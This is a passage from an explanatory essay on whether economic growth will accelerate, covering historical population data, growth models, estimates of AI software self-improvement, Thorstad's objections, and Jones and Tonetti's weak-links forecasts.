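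In the discussion below Garfinkel's post, Christiano uses a calculation to show that an error in a single figure, the population estimate for AD 1, could create the appearance of acceleration. Suppose population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1. That is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same method gives about 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is much more plausible.

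Christiano accepts that the early data are too poor to resolve the question, but thinks discarding them mostly leaves it as open as before. He prefers a model of continuous acceleration because it needs fewer parameters than a series of separate growth modes, and because growth since 1500, where the data are better, sped up over several centuries. Garfinkel replies that an industrial transition could itself take a few centuries. He adds that growth after 1500 got an unusual boost when crops such as potatoes and maize spread from the Americas.

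Garfinkel also estimated b from population data up to 1700 and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. The range includes zero, so he can't reject exponential growth, but if the data are sound, it excludes Kremer's value of about 1. Roodman replied that any b above zero is enough for a singularity, and most of Garfinkel's range is above zero. The estimate is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which b is near 1, but little evidence for or against a weaker version, in which b is positive but smaller.

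Both sides end up fairly uncertain. The blogger Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, writes in the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* that the record is a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with acceleration. Christiano says that, based on history alone, his answer is something like "maybe, maybe not". He still considers this conclusion important because many people assume that the future will resemble the recent past.

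If Garfinkel is right, the Industrial Revolution shows that growth can rise permanently but does little to help predict when another rise might come. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees with the statistician Cosma Shalizi that the singularity already happened, in the long nineteenth century, and doubts that such a profound change will come as quickly again.

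### Kurzweil's growth forecast

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his work on speech and text recognition, bases his forecasts on technology instead of population. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technology improves faster and faster because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He expected economic growth to become "double exponential", meaning that the growth rate would rise exponentially. Such a curve eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but, unlike a hyperbola, is finite at every date.

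In January 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the American economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year, the rate policymakers then treated as a speed limit. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), compared this with actual growth. If he was right, growth should have been at least 3.5% a year from about 2002. Up to 2024, it exceeded that rate only in 2004 and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil had also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but the one that began at the end of 2007 was the deepest since the Great Depression. He removed the paragraph containing the growth forecast from later printings. By January 2026, growth had again exceeded 3.5% in most recent quarters, though FAI points out that even a quarter at 5% would be within the normal range.

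Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, attributes the missing growth largely to free digital products that official output figures leave out. He values the time Americans spend on social media at over $1 trillion a year. Adding this to American output, which was about $21 trillion in 2019, would raise it by around 5%. Even if all of the benefit appeared after 2004, it would add only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. The estimate is also generous, since people who gave up social media would spend the time on something else they value. Free digital products may explain a small part of the shortfall, but counting them wouldn't produce the accelerating growth Kurzweil predicted.

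### The cancelled singularity

The blogger Scott Alexander, drawing on conversations with Christiano, argues that the long acceleration was real and ended around 1960. For most of recorded history before then, falling doubling times had pointed towards infinite output in the early twenty-first century. Alexander explains the change with Kremer's loop, in which more output led to more people, and so more inventors. The loop broke when people became richer and stopped having more children. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to UN figures that Roodman cites.

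Christiano suggests that total output may have stayed on its old accelerating path through the Industrial Revolution. The difference was that output began to grow faster than people could reproduce, so the gains went into higher incomes. Machines did much of the physical work that a larger population would have done. But tractors, as Alexander puts it, can't invent things, so they did not replace the inventors that a larger population would have included.

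One reader objected to the graph behind this argument. Alexander plotted doubling times against the number of years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the most recent points. Measuring from 2050 or 2100 instead bunches them together and makes the break around 1960 much less obvious. Christiano also made a version without a reference date, plotting growth against the size of the economy, and the slowdown still appears.

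The explanation has a timing problem. Fewer births slow the growth of total output once there are fewer new workers, but productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, and children not born in the late 1960s would not have become researchers until around 1990. American research effort also kept rising long after 1960, because a growing share of people worked in research. Falling birth rates therefore explain why acceleration did not resume better than they explain why productivity growth slowed when it did. Alexander allows for other causes, including the possibility that the easiest discoveries had already been made.

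If AI can do research, more wealth could again lead to more researchers. A richer society no longer produces many more people, but it could build more computers and run more AI researchers on them. Their discoveries would raise output, which would pay for further AI researchers. Alexander thinks this could restart hyperbolic growth even if the systems were not much smarter than people, as long as more money kept buying more research. He expects something else to limit growth eventually, though perhaps only after the economy has changed a great deal.

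## The view that growth depends on who does the research

Some economists and AI forecasters accept that ideas are getting harder to find but still expect growth to rise sharply. They think growth has been slow because people have had to do the research, and a country can't quickly raise and educate many more researchers. It could build computers much faster, so AI that can do research might remove this limit. Erdil and Besiroglu take this argument seriously partly because the same theory explains why growth sped up in farming societies and why it stopped accelerating in the twentieth century as population growth slowed.

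### The idea production function

The theory comes from a 1995 model by Charles Jones. Its main equation, the idea production function, describes how fast technology improves:

dA/dt = δ·S^λ·A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ lies between zero and one. If it is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their progress, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further research. If φ is below one, each 1% improvement takes more research than the last.

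Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δ·S^λ / A^(1−φ)

Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate n. The long-run growth rate follows in three steps:

1. The top of the fraction grows at λn a year.
2. The bottom grows at (1−φ)g a year.
3. Growth is steady only when these are equal, so g = λn/(1−φ).

Growth slows if technology grows faster than this, because the denominator then grows faster than the numerator, and it speeds up if technology grows more slowly.

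Erdil and Besiroglu put λ/(1−φ) at 0.32 for the American economy, using the work of Bloom and colleagues. Research effort that grows by 5% a year then raises TFP by 1.6% a year. If effort grows by only 1% a year, TFP growth falls to 0.3%. With a fixed number of researchers, technology keeps improving but its growth rate falls towards zero. As long as people do the research and populations level off, this equation implies growth about as slow as Gordon predicts.

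### Machines that do all the work

Now suppose that machines replace people in both production and research. Let K be the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI, and let output be A·K. If society invests a fixed share v of output in new machines, and wear and tear is small enough to ignore, K grows at the rate vA. If a fixed share of the machines does research, research effort grows at that rate too.

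1. The growth rate of technology, g, then rises or falls at the rate λvA − (1−φ)g.
2. Look for a path on which g stays proportional to A, so that g = aA. On this path g grows as fast as A does, at the rate aA.
3. Setting the two equal gives aA = λvA − (1−φ)aA, so a = λv/(2−φ).

For any φ below one, a is positive, so technology's growth rate rises in proportion to the level of technology. This is hyperbolic growth with b = 1. Technology also approaches this path from other starting points. If it were growing by 3% a year on this path, it would become infinite in 33 years. If ideas are harder to find, the value of a is smaller and the date is later, but growth still accelerates.

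The feedback is this strong because machines that build machines would multiply exponentially even if technology stopped improving. Any improvement in technology then permanently raises that growth rate.

Doubling the machines might not double output if land or energy is scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this by writing output as A·K^β, with β below one. Growth is then hyperbolic if λ/(1−φ) + β is greater than one. With their figure of 0.32 for λ/(1−φ), β only has to exceed 0.68.

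### Software that improves itself

A smaller loop could start without any new factories. AI systems could improve their own software while the number of computers stays the same. Let A now stand for the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research a given computer can do, and let C be the fixed amount of computing power. Research effort is C·A, and the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(λ+φ)

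The growth rate is δ·C^λ·A^(λ+φ−1). It rises with A only if λ + φ is greater than one, which is the same as

r = λ/(1−φ) > 1

The ratio r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling research makes the software four times as efficient, which more than makes up for the extra research the next doubling needs. If r is 0.5, it makes the software only 41% more efficient, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same threshold but uses r for the exponent λ + φ, so his values of r differ from those here.

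These equations assume that every improvement helps research immediately, but developers first have to build and train a new system. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that capability can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation takes at least six months, ten years contain at most 20 generations, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite. Growth could still be faster than any exponential. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself each generation passes 4 billion after five generations.

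Computing power would not stay fixed in practice either. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that total AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. AI companies pay for this largely with investors' money, and better AI helps them raise more. This feedback loop runs through the wider economy, so it is slower than one confined to software, but it could keep progress going when software improvements alone could not.

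### Where the stagnation data matter

Evidence that ideas get harder to find helps researchers estimate 1−φ. The size of 1−φ affects how soon growth takes off in an economy run entirely by machines, but it determines whether growth accelerates at all when software improves itself on fixed computing power. If software had the same r as the American economy as a whole, 0.32, its self-improvement would slow over time.

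The number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled about four times. So r, the number of times the product doubles for each doubling of research, is about 5 for chips. Because r differs so much between chips and the whole economy, r for software can only be estimated from data on software.

The slow growth in output per hour since the early 1970s is weaker evidence about either loop, because people were doing the research. The idea production function predicts slow growth whenever human research effort grows slowly. The findings of Fort and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this view. If companies already produce plenty of inventions that fail to raise output, millions of AI researchers might produce many more inventions without much economic growth.

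### Estimates of r

The equation for steady growth can also be used to measure r. If research effort and software efficiency have both grown at constant rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the efficiency of AI software has recently improved about 2.5-fold a year. The main evidence is the fall in the computing power that AI models need to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The number of staff at leading AI companies, his measure of research effort, has grown about 2.4-fold a year. In continuous rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07. He compares this with earlier estimates:

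| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli, mainly the computing power needed to run AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above one, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below it. Estimates of r depend heavily on the choice of data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count both staff and the computers used for experiments as research effort. They take both efficiency and effort to have tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1. But they also list two other estimates of efficiency growth. One is tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1. The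 other is 2.5-fold a year, for the main stage of training at the largest scale, which would lower r to 0.8.

Tadepalli thinks r is not enough on its own. In the simple model, enough weak researchers can match one great one, so some number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that AI must take over new kinds of research tasks quickly enough.

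To estimate how quickly this is happening, he uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. From the variation in length among METR's 96 tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needed people. This gives a second ratio, which also has to exceed one. He estimates it at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

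Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varying inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence and the data come from past AI development. The more useful result is that the speed of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, none led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

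Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments, which could be a serious omission. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others showing that many improvements in AI software help most in very large training runs. While these improvements were being made, the computing power used for training grew four- to fivefold a year. If that growth stopped, the same research might achieve much less, and estimates of r based on past data would be too high.

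### Thorstad's objections

The best-known philosophical case against runaway AI progress is *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024). Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will become many times more intelligent than people through a long period of accelerating growth. He separates this claim from weaker ones about the economy, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously.

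Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where each catch takes longer than the last. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He attributes these diminishing returns to the research problems themselves, so he thinks AI researchers would face them too.

Growth models already include diminishing returns, which they represent by setting φ below one. Thorstad himself notes in a footnote that diminishing returns concern what a fixed amount of research achieves. In the models, the amount of research increases as AI improves, and the outcome depends on whether this increase outweighs the diminishing returns. Even his main example, computer chips, doesn't clearly support him, because the number of transistors rose much faster than the research behind them. But he is right that machines that can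 design better machines don't automatically cause an explosion, contrary to what Good believed. If r is below one, the machines keep improving, but at a falling rate.

His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If programmers made nine-tenths of an algorithm run instantly but could not speed up the rest, the algorithm would run only ten times as fast. AI research could stall in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with algorithms whose results are easy to check, and some of these have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. They describe how this could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the parts that have not improved limit overall progress.

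Tadepalli replies that the share of work AI can't do may keep shrinking. His evidence comes from software and research tasks that professionals have completed under timed conditions. These tasks provide little evidence of how well AI can choose which problem to work on or carry out projects that take a team several years. A bottleneck might therefore appear well before AI has taken over all research, although a tenfold speed-up before then would still be a very large change.

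Thorstad also points to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Ord agrees that some limit would stop any explosion, and doubts that anyone in the field expects an infinite result. The important question is how far away the limit is. Erdil and Besiroglu note that human-level thinking needs no more energy or data than a person uses, since the human brain already does it. Explosive economic growth may need only large numbers of AI workers about as capable as people. Physical limits are therefore a smaller problem for such growth than for minds that surpass people as much as people surpass mice.

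Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips increased about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

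Whether capability rises steadily or exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. A 400-point lead in chess ratings means odds of about ten to one, so when a player's rating rises steadily, their odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Growth models mostly avoid this problem by measuring how much research AI can do per unit of computing power. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, changing the capability scale does not affect the result, which depends only on the strength of the whole feedback loop. But Ord points out that such models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leave open whether AI would also become far more intelligent. Anyone who makes that further claim still has to meet Thorstad's demand for a clear measure of intelligence.

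### His case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also responds to two philosophers who defended an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers would produce proportionally more intelligent systems. He compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing can't show that large gains would continue after the easy discoveries were gone. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than him but worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't connect intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems.

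In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom considered a case in which optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I. The rate of change is then proportional to I², so growth is hyperbolic. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

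Bostrom used Moore's law to argue that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, falls. He assumed that computers had doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that effort on chips rose 18-fold, and that adding transistors doesn't increase intelligence proportionally. He thinks Bostrom's other suggestions, such as training AI on the whole Library of Congress, could plausibly improve AI, but by far too little to support an intelligence explosion.

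Thorstad's criticisms refute Bostrom's argument, which ignored diminishing returns, but they don't apply to the newer growth models, which include diminishing returns. In the idea production function, Bostrom's case has φ = 1, so each 1% improvement takes as much research effort as the last. Bloom and colleagues found that this is false in most fields they studied. The newer models allow each improvement to take more effort, and software can still accelerate if r is above one, but estimates of r are too uncertain to tell whether it is.

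### Even odds of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen before 2100. Their estimate covers the whole economy, not just AI software. They must consider each step at least fairly likely. For example, a 70% chance of automation and a 70% chance of explosive growth after it would give combined odds of 49%. By their account, the researcher Tom Davidson had earlier given explosive growth this century a 30% chance even if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

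Besides hyperbolic growth, they consider what would happen if technology stopped improving and the economy just built more AI workers. They assume that software could match the human brain's efficiency and that the brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. The computing power for one AI worker would then cost about $15,000. At that price, their model gives growth above 30% a year if society invests at least 20% of its output, as Western countries have done in the past. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations, the cost rises to $150,000, and society would have to invest all of its output for the same growth. They cite hardware prices halving every 2.5 years, a rate that could offset the tenfold increase in about eight years.

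Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate the effect of a single, partial wave of automation. If machines could do 90% of tasks almost without limit and people moved to the remaining 10%, output would rise 100-fold, even if tasks were poor substitutes for one another, with substitutability near the low end of the range they consider plausible. But if that rise took longer than about 17 years, average growth would be below 30% a year. They regard this as their weakest argument, partly because all the world's computers at the time could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

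Regulation is one of the nine objections they review. They think it could delay explosive growth but is unlikely to prevent it, because rival countries would have strong reasons to use the technology. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of important machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers moved both abroad anyway. This shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from spreading. But England wanted its own factories to use the machines, whereas a government worried about AI might restrict its use at home.

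Their estimate is a judgement about many uncertain steps. The models give strong reason to think that AI able to replace people in nearly all work would speed up growth, but little evidence about whether or when developers will build it.

### Is the loop already running?

AI already does much of the routine work at AI companies. *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement") reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company released an early version of its coding tool. Willison (2026) describes a chart showing that the typical OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents, AI programs that write and run code, rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. These figures show heavy use, but not how much faster research is going.

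Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They put the return to research, r, at 1 and estimate the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5. The effect of capability on research therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

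Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. Reaching their threshold over the same 16 points would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

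The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Research also speeds up by less than the engineers do, since experiments still need computers. But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the most recent models may add more. The threshold is also uncertain. If r were 2.1, as the highest estimate of efficiency gains implies, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already pass it. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and lengthy acceleration.

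Direct tests of AI as a researcher give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which an April 2026 model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models. AI agents did less well in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, with each 1% gain taking roughly 16 hours of work. According to The Decoder, when METR gave six AI models the improved program and up to $10,000 of computing power, they made only small contributions.

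Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples within its reach. The robot may pick many apples quickly and then stop until someone builds a taller robot. Impressive early gains from AI therefore don't necessarily mean that steady progress will follow. That depends on whether the agent's discoveries help to build a more capable agent.

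Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI does. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic published only overall shares, without the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check which kinds of research AI has taken over.

The share of research work done by AI can rise rapidly without a similar rise in the speed of research. If AI took over a quarter of the work without taking up any staff time, and staff moved to the remaining three-quarters, research would go only about 1.33 times as fast. Under the same assumptions, AI would have to take over half the work to double the speed. The gain could be larger if AI also did tasks that staff had never had time for, and smaller if supervising it took up much of the time saved.

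Faster AI research might also leave the rest of the economy largely unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Improving an algorithm suits AI because a computer can check the result almost immediately, which is not possible for much other work.

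## The view that acceleration will be slow

Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and he thinks growth could eventually explode. But he expects the acceleration to take decades, because machines will depend for a long time on work that only people can do.

Jones is cautious partly because American growth stayed near 2% a year even as electricity and computers spread. Electricity transformed factories and cities within fifty years of Thomas Edison's experiments with electric light in the 1870s. In a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, Jones adds that many inventions of the past 150 years also automated part of the work of research, for example through better scientific instruments. If automating some research were enough to start runaway growth, it should have started already.

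Jones considers two explanations for the steady growth. One is that these inventions only kept growth from slowing, in which case AI may do the same for a while longer, a view he calls pessimistic but possible. The other is that weak links, the worst-performing parts of a process, limit what the whole can achieve. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, although its other parts were among the most advanced ever built. Similarly, a phone company has to design, manufacture, market and sell its phones, and failing at one of these can undo perfect work on the rest.

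Jobs also consist of many tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because reading scans is only part of their work. He expects wages to fall in jobs where AI can do every task, such as driving for Uber.

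### What free software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti express weak links as a production function, an equation that gives total output from the amount of each task completed:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output and Yᵢ is the amount of task i. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential.

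With two tasks and σ = 0.5, the equation becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If 2 units of each task are done, output is 1. Raising the first task tenfold, to 20, raises output to only 1.8. Even an infinite amount of the first task would raise output no higher than 2, the amount of the second.

The same equation shows how much the economy would gain if machines could do some of its tasks without limit:

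1. In a competitive market, tasks that account for a share s of GDP also make up a share s of the sum inside the brackets.
2. As the amount of these tasks goes to infinity, their part of the sum goes to zero, because the exponent is negative. A share 1 − s is left.
3. Raising this to the outer power multiplies output by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP. The table shows the gain in output at different values of σ.

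| σ | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. The gain from software is small at every value in the table, but the gain from cognitive work depends heavily on σ. At σ = 1, no task is essential and both gains would be infinite.

These figures leave out two effects that could make the gains much larger. First, they cover only what software does today, but AI may let software take over work that people now do, which would increase s. Second, the calculation holds the amount of all other work fixed, so people whose tasks are automated don't move to other work. If all cognitive workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%.

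This second effect helps explain why Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for partial automation was so much higher. If machines could do tasks worth 90% of GDP without limit, the formula with σ = 0.5 gives a tenfold gain in output. Moving all workers and equipment to the remaining tasks would multiply output by ten again, for a 100-fold gain.

### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much past growth came from automation. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm automates a task when machines become as cheap as workers, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving much faster than people do.

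TFP growth then has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is how fast people get better at their own tasks, plus any growth from other sources. To calculate it, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over, which no official statistics record. They asked Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to list essential tasks that people could in principle do and estimate how far each was automated in different years. By its estimates, tasks in American private business were on average 33% automated in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

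According to these estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The calculation for 1950–2023 then goes as follows:

1. The productivity of labour, adjusted for changes in its share of income, grew by 2.3% a year.
2. Automation lets the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ = 0.3, this accounts for 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points of that growth.
3. The baseline is therefore at most about −0.1% a year.
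4. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so the improvement of machines must have added about 1.3 points. Capital's share of income averaged 0.35, so machines improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people, using unrounded figures.

These are bounds because Jones and Tonetti assume that firms automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They support this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as complex calculations, are often easy for machines, while the reverse is true of walking and seeing.

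They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same rate but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. Better tractors and calculators would have made a few tasks extremely cheap, while people did the rest much as before. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero instead of rising to 42%.

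The 87% figure is very uncertain because it depends on σ and, even more, on Deep Research's answers. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, meaning that productivity would have declined. If the true rate of automation were half as high as Deep Research's answers imply, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti don't estimate the lost growth in that case. They call their use of Deep Research a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to check its consistency. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper gave a gap of 5 points or more, using a slightly different definition.

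The history of computing supports the weak-links argument without relying on Deep Research. The share of American business income going to computer owners rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom. It has since fallen to 3.0% because computing power became cheaper faster than its use grew, as expected when the elasticity is below one.

### Two simulated futures

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model from 2020 with two different rates of machine improvement. The first matches American private business since 1950. The second assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. These are the results of their March 2026 version:

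| | History continues | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person, 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Long-run result | Income 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite income around 2060, unless people must always do some tasks |

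Jones's slides from May 2026 give slightly higher figures, with growth of 13% by 2040 in the faster case. Both versions of that case overestimate growth in the first years of the simulation. The faster case begins in 2020 with growth of more than 4%, about twice the rate at which American output per hour has grown since late 2019, so if that path is possible, it will have to start later.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities: machines eventually do everything, people always do 3% of tasks, or the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If machines do everything, growth explodes. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth ends up at about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. But if past trends continue, growth looks the same in all three cases for the next 75 years.

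A single number, Φ, summarises the strength of the feedback when the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth in total output

Growth explodes if Φ is above one. Φ is 0.95 in the first simulation, or roughly (0.5 + 2.4) / 3, and 2.06 in the second. Even the slower first simulation is very close to the threshold, and its growth rate would eventually approach 19% a year. The two simulations differ mainly in how long growth takes to accelerate.

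Passing the threshold would not bring the explosion much closer. In a simplified version of the model, Φ − 1 plays the same role as b in the equation for hyperbolic growth, so output becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1) × growth rate) years. If machines took over 2% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7%, Φ would be about 1.1, and with initial growth of 2% the explosion would still be roughly four centuries away. In the faster case, the formula gives 23 years, but the explosion takes about 40 years in the full simulation because weak links slow growth.

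Other economists have forecast only the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be at most 1% higher on Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% higher on theirs. The larger gain would be substantial, comparable to that of the 1990s computer boom, but far from explosive growth.

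### Nordhaus's tests

Jones and Tonetti assume a low elasticity of substitution between tasks. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a high one. He asks how easily information technology can replace everything else the economy uses, including labour, energy and raw materials. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. We can infer little about total growth from this fall alone, because people also need things that computing can't provide, such as food.

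If the elasticity between information and other inputs is below one, slow-growing inputs eventually hold the economy back, and further improvements in computers hardly matter. If it is above one, firms can keep replacing slow-growing inputs with computers, and growth accelerates:

1. Computers receive a growing share of income until output is almost proportional to A·K, where K is the stock of computers and A is their quality.
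2. If firms invest a fixed share of output in new computers, K grows at a rate proportional to A.
3. If A rises by 10% a year, the growth rate of K also rises by 10% a year. Growth of 5% becomes 13% after a decade.

In this model, the growth rate has no upper limit, but output stays finite at every date. Output follows a path more like Kurzweil's double exponential than a hyperbolic curve. Nordhaus defines the singularity as the point when growth exceeds 20% a year. Growth becomes extreme after about 70 years in his example, which assumes an elasticity of 1.25, a constant number of workers and capital that improves by 10% a year. Wages also rise rapidly, because total output grows faster than workers' share of it shrinks.

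Highly elastic consumer demand could also raise growth, by shifting spending toward the products whose prices fall fastest, but it could not cause a singularity. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 and found that the share of spending on those products fell slightly instead, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

He then tested six predictions about production, using data up to about 2015. If a singularity were approaching, each of these should hold:

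| Prediction | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above one | Close to one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
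| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, mainly because of intellectual property | Positive |
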